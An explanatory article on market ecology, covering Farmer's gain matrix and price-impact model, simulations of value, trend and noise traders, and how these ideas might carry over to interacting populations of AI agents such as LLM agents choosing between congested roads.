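# Trading algorithm ecology as a model for populations of AI agents

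## Trading strategies as species

Market ecology applies concepts from population biology to financial markets. It treats a trading strategy as a species, the capital invested in the strategy as the species' population, and mispricings as food. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer worked out the mathematics in the 1990s. He and others have since used it to study why prices swing more than the news seems to warrant, and why profitable strategies tend to become less profitable as more money follows them. Many AI systems now also act in shared environments where each one's success depends on what the others do, so some of the market findings may apply to them too.

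### How strategies meet in the price

A strategy here is a rule that turns information into trades. A trading algorithm is a computer program that carries out such a rule by reading prices or other data and sending orders to an exchange, with little human involvement. In the early 2010s, Foresight's *Future of computer trading*, a British government project, estimated that fast automated trading made up over a third of the volume in UK shares and close to three-quarters in US shares.

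Value investors estimate what a share is worth, for instance from the dividends they expect it to pay. They buy when the price is below the estimate and sell when it is above. Trend followers buy shares that have been rising and sell shares that have been falling, without estimating what they are worth. Noise traders mostly trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) describes them as non-professionals who don't track the market closely but still lean slightly towards buying when shares are cheap.

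Market makers offer to buy from anyone who wants to sell and to sell to anyone who wants to buy. A bank that changes money for travellers does the same when it sells euros to a British customer at one rate, buys them from a French customer at a slightly lower one, and keeps the difference (the "spread") as a fee for being available to trade. The comparison comes from Foresight's *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a 2011 review by Farmer and the economist Spyros Skouras.

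Trades move prices because buying and selling rarely balance. Suppose traders want to buy 10,000 shares and sell 4,000. A market maker has to supply the other 6,000 from its own stock. It raises the price, partly to keep that stock from running down and partly because the buyers may know something it doesn't. On an electronic exchange, a large purchase raises the price more directly, by using up the cheapest standing offers and moving on to more expensive ones. Economists call this change in price market impact.

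Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* bases its analysis on market impact, the effect of trades on prices. Strategies affect one another through these price changes. When a trend follower buys a share, for example, the price rises, and a value investor who would have bought at the old price may sell instead. Farmer uses market impact to derive equations for which strategies gain at the expense of which others.

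### The correspondence with biology

Farmer matched the parts of a market to the parts of an ecosystem item by item. The main entries, with food and reproduction added from the way he and his co-authors use them, are these:

| Ecosystem | Market |
|---|---|
| Species | Trading strategy |
| Individual organism | Trader |
| Population, or abundance | Capital invested in the strategy |
| Food | Market inefficiency |
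| Niche | A possible flow of money |
| Reproduction | Reinvested profit, plus new money from investors |
| Selection | Allocation of capital among strategies |
| Mutation and recombination | Creation of new strategies |

An inefficiency is any pattern in prices that a trader could predict and profit from. Mutual funds produce one as a by-product of rebalancing. Many of them aim to hold each stock at a fixed share of the portfolio, so when one stock rises and another falls, the manager sells some of the first and buys some of the second. These trades push both prices back toward their earlier levels, and anyone who can predict the reversal can profit from it. The Foresight review compares this rebalancing to the species at the bottom of a food web, which gather energy from the sun and feed everything above them. Farmer extends the comparison to strategies that people follow for some purpose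 other than trading profit, likening them to plants and speculators to animals.

A strategy's capital corresponds to a species' abundance because it sets the size of the strategy's orders, which determines how much of the available profit it can take and how far it moves the price. Reproduction corresponds to growth in capital. A strategy that earns 10% and reinvests it trades 10% larger the next year. Capital can also grow faster than profits alone would allow, since investors put new money into funds with a good record and withdraw it from funds with a bad one. Whether one large fund or ten small ones hold the capital makes little difference to the price, so it is natural to count strategies rather than traders.

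How far should anyone take this? Farmer calls the analogy "by no means exact", and says that he included some of the entries mainly to provoke thought. He finds no biological counterpart for the price, a public number that nearly every participant sees at once and that constrains them all. Nothing stops a trader from mixing two strategies, either, whereas species mostly cannot interbreed, so one might expect strategies to shade into each other with no clear boundaries. (People also invent strategies on purpose, which mutation does not do.)

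Farmer still expects some clustering, because knowledge is costly and traders specialise. As evidence, the Foresight review cites a commercial database that sorts thousands of hedge funds into eleven categories, and the pressure on managers to stay inside a recognised style. This is decent evidence that investors find the labels useful, but weaker evidence that the strategies themselves form eleven clusters.

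### Efficient markets and the paradox inside them

Market ecology departs from the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Lo (2007), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, traces the idea to Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama, who reached it independently in the 1960s. He illustrates it with a joke in which an economist tells a companion not to bother picking up a $100 bill from the pavement, because if it were real, someone would have taken it already.

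If traders can tell that a share is too cheap, they buy it, which raises the price until it is no longer cheap. After that, only news can move the price, and news is by definition unpredictable. So the harder people compete to forecast prices, the more random prices become.

The evidence on market efficiency is mixed and hard to interpret. Lo and Craig MacKinlay found that weekly returns on US stock indexes from 1962 to 1985 did not follow a random walk, though individual stocks mostly passed the same test. Shares in small companies long did unusually well around the turn of the year, but trading costs may cancel most of the profit from such patterns. Lo also points out that any test of efficiency depends on assumptions about both what information prices contain and how prices form, so a failed test does not show which assumption was wrong. Even people who believe markets are efficient can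 define efficiency loosely. *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction* (Farmer, 2021) quotes the economist Fischer Black, who held that markets are efficient and that prices are within a factor of two of true value 90% of the time.

The idea that prices are always right also has a logical problem. Finding mispriced shares costs money. If prices were always right, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would do the work that keeps prices right. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Each trader can either pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's future return, or pay nothing and try to infer it from the price. When informed traders learn good news, they bid the price up, which reveals part of what they know. The more informed traders there are, the more the price reveals,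 and the smaller their advantage over everyone else.

The price reveals only part of what informed traders know, because the supply of the asset varies randomly and an uninformed trader can't tell whether a high price means good news or a short supply. Traders therefore switch between paying for information and going without it until both choices leave them equally well off. Grossman and Stiglitz call the outcome an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

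Without the random variation, the model has no competitive equilibrium. If some traders are informed, the price reveals everything they know, so nobody has a reason to pay for information. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader could profit by buying information, as long as it is cheap enough. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their results only for normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, though the verbal argument seems to need much weaker assumptions.

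Market ecology starts from the inefficiency that remains in a mostly efficient market. Farmer and Skouras argue that markets come close to efficiency, but that some smaller inefficiencies must always remain. As a first approximation, the efficient market hypothesis is a good guide, and it correctly predicts that we cannot all get rich from simple strategies. It is much less useful for explaining which inefficiencies exist in a given year, who profits from them, and what happens to them when a new kind of trader arrives. Scholl and colleagues present market ecology as a complement to the efficient market view, with its own research questions.

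The ecological approach and standard equilibrium theory differ on one assumption. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008) explain in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* that standard equilibrium theory assumes each participant is too small to affect prices. If that were literally true, strategies could not affect one another.

### Where the idea came from

Farmer wrote versions of *Market force, ecology, and evolution* in 1994 and 1998 while working at Prediction Company, a trading firm, and *Industrial and Corporate Change* published the paper in 2002. *Frontiers of Finance*, a short 1999 review by Farmer and the economist Andrew Lo, described markets as places where participants compete and adapt, though not necessarily optimally.

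Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, then extended the idea to psychology, arguing that loss aversion, overconfidence and other apparent irrationalities are to be expected in people who use simple rules of thumb to adapt to a changing environment. Lo describes his version as qualitative. Most of what can be tested against AI agents comes from Farmer's version, because it has equations.

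Farmer and Skouras applied the ecological view to computer trading in their work for the Foresight review, published in journal form as *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* (2013). They argued for thinking about algorithms ecologically because the algorithms of that time were so limited. Each program followed hard-wired rules and could not handle situations its programmer had not foreseen. Programs therefore had to specialise, and the many jobs in a market required many different programs.

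Ten years later, the London School of Economics' retrospective on the review, *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023), described the field as still at an early stage of its first task, classifying the algorithms in real markets and measuring how they interact. Market ecology has a good deal of theory and simulation but less measurement.

### Populations of AI agents

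An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions towards a goal. Most are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent population consists of many such agents, of one type or several, whose results depend on one another. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that these populations, rather than isolated models, are now the relevant thing to study.

The retrospective on the Foresight review suggests, as a rule of thumb, that ecology is worth using when agents are numerous, clearly distinct, and strongly interacting. AI agents can easily be numerous and can interact strongly, but their distinctness is more doubtful. The old argument that agents are distinct because they are hard-wired specialists does not apply to language models, since the same model can write code and negotiate a purchase. If AI agents do form species, something else must separate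 them, such as the underlying model, its instructions, or the tools and data it can access.

Capital has no exact equivalent here either. In a market it does two jobs at once, because it measures how much of a strategy there is and also sets how hard the strategy pushes on everyone else. At least three quantities could stand in for it:

- **Running copies** are the obvious head count. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population in this way. It grows when someone deploys new instances or recruits existing systems, and it shrinks when agents exhaust their computing budgets, lose access to resources, or get caught or shut down. But a thousand idle copies have no effect on anybody.
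- **Computing budget** is closer to capital in spirit. Agents spend it in order to act, and a type that brings in revenue can pay for more of it.
- **Share of tasks**, meaning the fraction of the available work that goes to each type, tracks influence on the others best. The trouble is that it is partly a measure of success already, so using it to explain success risks going in a circle.

Probably no single choice is right for every case, but a result about head counts may not hold for budgets, and it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

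For a finding about markets to carry over in full, an agent population has to meet three conditions:

1. Each type's results depend on which other types are present, and in what amounts.
2. The types' shares of the population respond to those results.
3. New variants keep appearing.

Farmer's summary of market ecology includes the first two, that profits depend on the wealth of the other strategies and that wealth responds to profits. The supply of new strategies corresponds to the "mutation" entry in his older table.

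Dependence on the mix is the easiest of these to find among AI agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents compete for a resource of limited capacity. Each receives the recent attendance figures, uses a language model to predict the next one, and tries for access or holds back. Whether an agent should try depends entirely on how many others do, and this would be true even if the population never changed.

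Whether shares respond to results is a separate question, and often an administrative decision. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated landscape in which agents gather energy and can reproduce, so success increases their numbers until the population reaches a cap of 60. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled on the rich patches once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring. A company that fixes the number of agents it runs imposes a similar cap.

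New variants can come from a developer who releases a model or a user who rewrites an agent's instructions, but they may also arise without either. *Conversable Complexity* locates the evolution in what surrounds the agents, including their communication habits, shared conventions and accumulated knowledge, all of which can change while the underlying model stays the same.

Market findings differ in how many of the three conditions they need. Crowding, the fall in returns when many use the same strategy, needs only dependence on the mix, so fifty identical agents can get in each other's way even if nobody adds or removes one. Boom-and-bust cycles in the numbers of each type also require that shares respond to results. Succession, in which new strategies displace the dominant ones, requires a supply of new variants as well. An operator who fixes the models, the instructions and the number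 of agents may still have a crowding problem but has ruled out most of the other effects.

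## How price impact makes one strategy profit from another

Strategies in Farmer's model affect one another only through the price, so their interactions depend on the rule for how far an order moves it. The model has directional traders, who follow the strategies, and a market maker, who fills their orders. In each period, the traders look at past prices and send orders to buy or sell at whatever price they can get. The market maker then shifts the price in response and fills every order at the new price. Nobody knows that price in advance, because it depends on everyone's orders.

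### The impact rule

To pin down the rule, Farmer requires that two orders in succession move the price to the same place as one order equal to their sum. If the percentage change also depends only on the net order and not on the price itself, one form remains:

log P(t+1) − log P(t) = ω / λ

Here P is the price and ω is the net order, all purchases minus all sales. The constant λ is the liquidity, the net purchase that would multiply the price by about 2.7. If λ is $100 million, a net purchase of $1 million raises the price by about 1%, and a subsequent net sale of $1 million returns it to its starting level. Farmer also adds a random term for news that moves the price without any trading.

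Price impact alone is enough for one trader to profit at another's expense. Suppose a share costs $100 and a pension fund is going to buy $1 million of shares tomorrow. A trader who knows this buys $0.5 million today, which raises the price to about $100.50, and pays that price. The fund's purchase then raises the price to about $101.50. The trader sells, which lowers the price to about $101, and receives that price. The trader makes about 50 cents a share, and the fund pays about 50 cents a share more than it otherwise would have.

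If the trader had bought the full $1 million, it would have paid $101. Its sale would then have brought the price from $102 back to $101, and the trader would have made nothing.

### Splitting profit into pairs

The general formula follows in a few steps. A strategy's position is the value of the shares it holds, which is negative if the trader has borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Its order is the change in its position from one period to the next. Its profit in a period is the position it carried in, times the return (the percentage change in the price):

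profit of j = xⱼ(t−1) × r(t)

By the impact rule, the return is the sum of everyone's orders divided by λ, plus the effect of news. Putting that sum into the profit equation breaks j's profit into one piece for each strategy i:

xⱼ(t−1) × [xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1)] / λ

Averaging over many periods turns these products into correlations. The average profit of j is then 1/λ times a sum of terms G(ij), plus whatever j earns from dividends and news. The sum has one term for every strategy i, including j itself:

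G(ij) = σᵢ σⱼ [ρᵢⱼ(1) − ρᵢⱼ(0)]

G(ij) is the profit of j due to i. The σ's are the standard deviations of the two positions, which measure their typical sizes. ρᵢⱼ(1) is the correlation between i's position in one period and j's position in the period before. It is high when j already holds what i is about to buy. ρᵢⱼ(0) is the correlation between their positions in the same period.

Strategy j gains by anticipating strategy i, because i's purchases raise the value of what j already owns. If the two strategies are similar, j loses money when i eventually sells what they both hold, since the sale lowers the value of j's holding.

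A strategy resembles itself perfectly, so its own term, G(jj), can never be positive. The strategy buys at prices its own buying has raised and sells at prices its own selling has lowered, and traders call the resulting loss market friction. Friction grows with the square of the position and depends on turnover. It is zero for a strategy that never trades and highest for one that flips from buying to selling every period.

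Farmer calls the table of all these terms the gain matrix. It is a kind of interaction matrix, a table of how each type's presence changes each other type's results. The signs of the two entries for a pair of strategies give their relationship:

| Relationship | G(ij), profit of j due to i | G(ji), profit of i due to j |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | negative | negative |
| Predation, with i the predator | negative | positive |
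| Mutualism | positive | positive |

Farmer found it surprising that mutualism is possible. The simplest case is two strategies that always take opposite positions. When one buys, the other sells the same amount, so their orders cancel, the price doesn't move, and each avoids the friction it would face alone.

Later papers by Farmer and Geanakoplos and by Scholl and colleagues reverse the order of the indices, so that Gᵢⱼ is the effect of j on i. A reader who applies Farmer's table to their numbers will therefore swap predator and prey. Their entries also measure a slightly different quantity, how much i's return changes when j's capital grows. Ecological usage doesn't settle the order, since the interaction matrix in *Spectral properties and phase diagrams of sparse antagonistic random matrices* (2026) puts the species that causes the effect first, as Farmer's original does.

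### A worked example

Suppose strategy i's position on any day has a correlation of 0.5 with its position one day later and 0.25 with its position two days later. Each day, strategy j takes the position that i will take the next day, as if it could read i's order schedule a day ahead. Both strategies have the same size, and σ and λ are both 1.

| Term | ρ(1) | ρ(0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(ij), what j gets from i | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
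| G(ji), what i gets from j | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| G(ii), i's own friction | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| G(jj), j's own friction | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first row contains a 1 because j's position yesterday equals i's position today. In the second row, i's position yesterday is two days away from j's position today, which gives 0.25.

The signs make j a predator and i its prey. But j's total profit is zero, because it loses to friction everything it gains from i. Strategy i loses 0.75 in total, and with no dividends or news, all of it goes to the market maker.

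A smaller predator does better. Let s be the size of j relative to i. What j takes from i grows in proportion to s, while its friction grows with s², so j's profit is

0.5s − 0.5s²

j's profit peaks at 0.125 when s = 0.5, falls to zero at s = 1, and is negative beyond that. Its return per dollar falls linearly as s grows, from 0.5 when j is very small to 0.25 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 1.

Farmer calls the capital at which a strategy's total profit is highest its carrying capacity, which here is s = 0.5. Ecologists use the same term for the population at which growth stops. For a trader who reinvests every profit, growth stops at s = 1, where the strategy makes no profit.

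How likely is a trader to stop at the right point? Farmer, writing from experience, says that even the best traders struggle to estimate their own impact, and that an error of a factor of two is easy to make. In this example, a factor of two is the whole distance from the peak to zero. (The calculation also assumes that j is alone in exploiting i, and several traders sharing the same pattern will between them tend to overshoot.)

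### From profits to population dynamics

Farmer next lets each strategy's capital, which has been fixed so far, respond to profit. In each period, a strategy's capital changes by its profit times a reinvestment rate a, plus an inflow γ that doesn't depend on profit. The reinvestment rate is above 1 when investors add their own money.

Positions scale with capital, so G(ij) becomes a number gᵢⱼ multiplied by the capital of both strategies. The equation for the capital c of strategy j is then

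dcⱼ/dt = cⱼ × [mⱼ + (aⱼ/λ) × Σᵢ gᵢⱼ cᵢ] + γⱼ

where mⱼ is the rate at which j would grow from reinvested dividends and news gains alone. These are the generalized Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of interacting populations in ecology. An ecologist would read c as the number of animals of each species, m as a species' growth rate on its own, g as the effect of one species on another, and γ as immigration.

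The original predator-prey equations, devised by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s, are best known for their cycles. Foxes multiply while hares are plentiful, eat most of the hares, and starve, after which the hares recover. The two strategies in the worked example settle at steady sizes instead. Suppose outside income alone makes i's capital grow by 3% per period, j has no such income, and both reinvest all their profits. Both strategies then settle at 4% of λ with hardly any overshoot, because friction, which is absent from the classic equations, holds each of them back. The predator also ends up at s = 1, where it earns nothing, because it keeps reinvesting blindly past the point where its profit peaks.

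A market of N strategies can have as many as 2ᴺ resting points, so its final state may depend on its starting state. Farmer also reports simulations, run with Shareen Joshi, that seem to be chaotic and never settle.

### Why the market needs money from outside

Without the 3% of outside income, both strategies shrink toward zero. Strategy i loses money to its own friction and to j, and as i shrinks, j earns less from it.

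Any group of directional traders in the model also loses money on average. Without dividends or other gains from outside, the profits of all participants, including the market maker, add up to zero, and the market maker makes a profit on average. Clever strategies can change which traders lose fastest, but they can't make the group profitable.

Farmer concludes that a market has to be an open system for anything interesting to happen in it. The outside money can come from dividends or from people who trade for reasons other than profit, whom he compares to plants in an ecosystem. For example, an importer who buys euros to pay for a shipment moves the price against itself and accepts the cost because it needs the euros. Farmer's other cases include people who sell shares to live on the proceeds and funds that attract investors through psychological appeal.

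The same bookkeeping applies to AI agents that sell services to one another and pay for their own computing. If no customer outside the group pays in, their combined budget shrinks every period, so the growth of the most successful agents doesn't show that the group could support itself.

### How well the assumptions hold

Farmer says he doesn't consider his impact rule an accurate description of real markets. The rule assumes that impact is permanent and proportional to order size, and both assumptions are questionable for large orders.

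Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa added the pieces back together and measured how far the whole order moved the price. The impact grew with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. This held for all 2,299 of their stock samples, within statistical error. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reached the same result for Apple shares over 178 trading days, where a square root fitted the data much better than a straight line. For small orders, a straight line is about right, according to *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (2026).

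The impact of a large order also fades once the trading stops. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, set out to reconcile this with another regularity: over a given period, the average price change is roughly proportional to the net imbalance of everyone's orders. In their model both can be true, because many large orders overlap and traders' orders tend to be in the same direction. This gives some support to Farmer's rule, which is about the net order. The rule seems to describe the market's overall flow better than it describes what one large trader pays.

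With square-root impact, friction in the worked example grows with s to the power 1.5 instead of s². It still outgrows the gains, so a carrying capacity still exists. If friction at s = 1 stays the same, the peak moves only from 0.5 to about 0.44.

Fading matters more. Under permanent impact, the trader's best possible position was to buy $0.5 million ahead of the pension fund. If the price had slipped back to $100 before the fund bought, the fund would have pushed it to $101, and the trader's sale would have lowered it to $100.50. The trader had paid that same price, so the position would have earned nothing.

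The split into pairs is more sensitive to the choice of price rule than the carrying capacity is. It is exact when the price moves in proportion to the net order, and a close approximation when the logarithm of the price does, as in Farmer's version. Under other rules, strategy i's effect on strategy j depends on what the other strategies are doing, so a table of pairwise effects can at best describe small changes around one particular mix of strategies.

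The population equations need two further assumptions. Reinvestment has to be slow enough that capital barely changes while profits average out. The correlations between strategies also have to stay fixed as capital moves between them. These correlations shifted only a little in Farmer's numerical experiments, but Scholl and colleagues found the equations a poor approximation in their simulated market, where returns depended heavily on how capital was divided among the strategies.

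### What replaces the price among AI agents

A price combines the effects of everyone's trades and determines what each trader's position is worth. For AI agents that don't trade, the load on a shared resource, such as a road, a wireless channel or a pool of computing time, often combines the effects of their actions and determines how well each agent does.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of AI agents chose repeatedly between two roads. A road's travel time in minutes was 20 + 80n/N, where n is the number of agents on it and N is the group size. This rule is linear, so it splits into pairwise effects, as Farmer's does. In a group of 50, an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Relative to those 60 minutes, each agent on your road, including you, adds 0.8 minutes to your trip, and each agent on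 the other road subtracts 0.8 minutes.

Unlike in the market, two agents on the same road slow each other down by the same amount, so their entries in the interaction matrix are always equal. This allows competition between agents that mostly pick the same road and mutualism between agents that mostly pick different ones, but it rules out predation.

Farmer noticed the reason in the El Farol problem, an older puzzle of the same type in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. He pointed out that such games include the penalty for resembling others, which is the second half of his formula, but not the reward for anticipating them, which is the first. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes earlier theory predicting that the players in these games split into groups that make opposite choices. Those groups are mutualists in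 the terms of the gain matrix.

This helps interpret one result of the road experiment. In groups of 15 AI agents and 5 people, all of whom had received a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The agents were losing time to one another, though it looks as if the people were exploiting them. Each person who took the quieter road made the agents' trips shorter than if that person had taken the crowded one, and groups of 20 agents given the same warning averaged 95 minutes.

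There is no predation here because the load resets to zero each round. In a market, a purchase has a lasting effect on the price, so a trader can profit by buying before others do, but arriving early on a road one day gives a driver no advantage the next. If agents could reserve computing time or charging slots and resell them, acting early would be profitable, and so would predicting what other agents will soon need. Whether AI agents can prey on one another in this way probably depends less on how clever they are than on whether they can claim the resource ahead of time.

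Some shared resources behave less smoothly than the road. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, agents that try for access score +1 if the total number of attempts stays within capacity and −1 if it doesn't, and agents that hold back score the reverse. With a capacity of four, a third attempt doesn't change anyone else's score, but a fifth reverses everyone's, so no fixed table of pairwise effects can describe the game.

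Traders also all see the same price as a number, whereas many AI agents act on a text description of their situation, and the wording can change how they interact. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle and let each one move forward, move back or stay put after reading where the others were. Agents running on a GPT model bunched together in all 12 runs when the text gave a few summary statistics, and in none when it gave a histogram. Agents running on a Claude model did the opposite when the steps were larger. The histogram gave more detail than the summary, so this comparison changed the information as well as the wording, but the GPT model's choices also shifted when only the layout of the same numbers changed.

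These agents had no goal, so the experiment measures movement, not profit. It does suggest that an interaction matrix measured for AI agents would depend on both the model and the description. In Farmer's terms, the description is part of the strategy, so a developer who reformats a status report may unintentionally introduce a new species.

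## Why a strategy's returns depend on which others are present

Farmer's population equations give each pair of strategies fixed coefficients, so a predator remains a predator however the market's capital is divided. This is a strong assumption, because a trend follower can profit only if prices trend, which depends on everyone who trades. Scholl and colleagues built a simulated market to measure density dependence, meaning how much a strategy's returns depend on the capital invested in it and in each of the others. They found that two strategies can help each other under one division of capital and be predator and prey under another.

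### A market with three strategies

The simulated market contains a bond that pays 1% a year and a stock whose dividends grow at an uneven rate, with fast or slow growth tending to persist a little. Three funds trade the stock, and each represents all the investors who follow one strategy. The value fund estimates what the stock is worth from its past dividends, but ignores the persistence in their growth. The trend fund compares the two latest prices and buys if the price has risen. The noise fund multiplies the value fund's estimate by a random factor that drifts away from 1 and can take years to return, so its estimate can stay too high or too low for all that time.

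Each fund calculates how many shares it would hold at any given price, and the simulation clears the market by setting the price at which the funds' total demand equals the number of shares that exist. Scholl and colleagues describe Farmer's impact rule as a linear approximation to this process that suppresses density dependence.

Scholl and colleagues first held each strategy's wealth constant, resetting it as trading went on, and measured average returns for many different divisions of wealth. Each strategy earned its best returns when it held a small share of the wealth. With noise traders at 42% of the wealth, the returns of value investors and trend followers both fell steadily as their own share grew. When trend followers held most of the wealth, prices became turbulent and no strategy reliably outperformed the others. Scholl and colleagues doubt that real markets reach that state except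 in extreme conditions.

All three strategies earned the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders held about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. This was slightly more than the 2% from buying and holding the stock, but the strategies' risks differed. The Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return by the standard deviation of its returns, was 0.50 for noise traders, 0.44 for trend followers, 0.31 for value investors and 0.22 for holding the stock. Noise traders had the best ratio even though their decisions are mostly random. Because the ratios differ, investors who cared about risk would probably shift the balance point somewhat.

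Once each strategy's profits and losses could change its wealth, wealth shares drifted on average towards the balance point from most starting mixes. Individual runs wandered far more, and after 200 simulated years their shares were often more than 20% away from balance. Some large shifts took over a century.

The wandering comes mostly from luck. Showing that one strategy has a better Sharpe ratio than another takes about (s/ΔS)² years, where ΔS is the difference between the ratios and s is the required confidence in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1 and the usual two standard deviations, that is (2/0.1)², or 400 years. Investors who move money based on five years of results are therefore mostly responding to chance. Making investors chase profits harder sped up the approach to balance only slightly, and at the highest setting one fund nearly always went bankrupt.

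### How the relationships change with the mix

Near the balance point, Scholl and colleagues estimated this interaction matrix:

| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89 | +0.89 | +0.82 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

The entry of +26.6 means that if noise traders' wealth grew by 1% of the market's total, value investors would earn about 0.27 percentage points more a year. The entries on the diagonal are negative, which means each strategy's returns fall as its own wealth grows. This effect is about twenty times as strong for trend followers as for noise traders.

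Every other entry is positive, so each strategy gains when either of the others grows. This surprised the researchers, who explain that almost nothing is left to exploit at the balance point. Extra money in any one strategy pushes prices out of line, and the other two can profit from the error.

Strategies in this mutualism can still compete for capital. Suppose 1% of the market's wealth moves from value investors to noise traders. Adding up the entries gives a rise of about 0.37 percentage points in value investors' return, and falls of about 0.02 in noise traders' and 0.04 in trend followers'. Value investors, who lost the money, now earn a higher return than noise traders, who received it, and this tends to bring the money back.

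When value investors held 55% of the wealth, noise traders 26% and trend followers 19%, more value investors still raised the trend followers' return (+6.87), but more trend followers now lowered the value investors' return (−1.89). The trend followers had become predators of the value investors, although both still followed the same rules.

The harm to the prey is small, about 0.02 percentage points a year for each 1% of the market's wealth added to trend following. There is stronger evidence that a large benefit to value investors, +22.4 at the balance point, had disappeared. Either way, a label such as "predator" applies to a pair of strategies in a particular mix, and may be wrong for the same pair in another mix.

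### Food chains and loops

Ecologists summarise who eats whom with trophic levels. Grass is at level 1, the zebra that eats it at level 2 and the lion that eats the zebra at level 3. For mixed diets, the level of species i is

Tᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Tⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of species j in the diet of i. An animal that eats half grass and half zebra would be at level 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

To find a strategy's "diet", Scholl and colleagues removed each of the other strategies in turn and recorded how much of its return disappeared. At the balance point, noise traders had a trophic level of 1, value investors 2 and trend followers 3. This chain is compatible with a matrix in which all the strategies help one another, because the matrix measures the effect of a small change in wealth, while the trophic level depends on what happens when a strategy is removed entirely.

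In some mixes, the three strategies exploit each other in a loop. This happens when noise traders hold 5% of wealth, value investors 15% and trend followers 80%. Value investors exploit noise traders, whose errors eventually correct themselves. Trend followers exploit value investors, whose trading makes successive price changes resemble each other. Noise traders exploit trend followers, who make prices swing too far.

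If each strategy in such a loop got its whole return from the next, the noise traders would have to be three levels above themselves, so the equation has no solution and the levels are undefined. Similar loops occur in biology when species eat their own kind or feed on dead matter. Loops are common in the simulated market, and after the early years its mix of strategies usually contains either the simple chain or a loop.

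### How far the mix explains prices

Scholl and colleagues then followed one 200-year run from the balance point and checked whether each day's division of wealth could explain two market faults, volatility (how much the price swings) and mispricing (how far the price is from the stock's underlying value). Wealth explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Both rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with the wealth of value investors. Noise traders made little difference to either.

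Volatility was low and nearly constant across most mixes of strategies, but high beyond a sharp boundary. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost wealth while trend followers still had plenty. Farmer and Geanakoplos had earlier suggested that a market's stability may depend on a proper diversity of strategies, and this result makes their suggestion more specific.

The 79% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers fitted the equation to the same run it explains. The run supplied about 50,000 daily observations, but wealth changes so slowly that neighbouring days are nearly identical. A fairer test would fit the equation to one run and apply it to another. Applying the equation to a real market would require knowing how much money follows each strategy, which regulators could in principle work out from balance sheets.

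### Whether populations settle, take over or cycle

Scholl and colleagues judged simple Lotka-Volterra equations a poor approximation because the strategies' effects on one another changed so much with the mix of strategies. They left open whether financial markets have sustained predator-prey cycles. In their run, the wealth of value investors and trend followers rose and fell together, whereas in a textbook cycle the predator population peaks after the prey population.

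The balance point depends on the model. Vie, Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evology*, simulated the same three styles with more realistic fund flows, varied opinions about value, and trend followers who looked back over different periods. They ran each of 500 starting mixes ten times for 150 simulated years. Value investors ended with about 70% of the wealth from most starting points, and noise traders usually with 5% to 20%. If trend followers began with a very large share, the other strategies died out early. Returns again depended strongly on the mix, so that finding seems more reliable than any particular set of proportions.

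Solomon and Levy's *Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns* describes an older model, the Levy-Levy-Solomon model, in which a single difference between investors produces several outcomes. Each investor remembers the stock's last k returns and considers each equally likely to recur.

If all investors remember the same number of past steps, k, the market alternates between booms and crashes. A boom produces one enormous return, and investors stay heavily in the stock for as long as they remember it. After k steps they forget it, and the next sizeable dip sets off a crash. They then remember the crash for k steps and stay out of the stock. A full cycle therefore lasts slightly more than 2k steps.

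With two memory lengths in the same market, the result depended on the ratio between them:

| Memory lengths | Division of wealth | Price cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | The 10-step investors take everything | About 24 steps |
| 10 and 26 | The two take turns, with the 26-step investors ahead most of the time | Switches between about 24 and 56 steps |
| 10 and 36 | Both survive, with 70–80% held by the 36-step investors | Set by the 10-step investors |

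(One sentence in the paper names the 10-step investors as the losers of the first contest. The wealth figure's caption, the 24-step cycle and the paper's own reasoning all point to them as the winners.)

The first case, which Solomon and Levy call predation, looks more like one competitor driving out another, because the winners carry on alone, whereas a predator that ate its last prey would starve. The second case is the closest to a population cycle, although the leader changes at irregular intervals. With three memory lengths (10, 141 and 256 steps), no regular cycle remained and prediction became very difficult.

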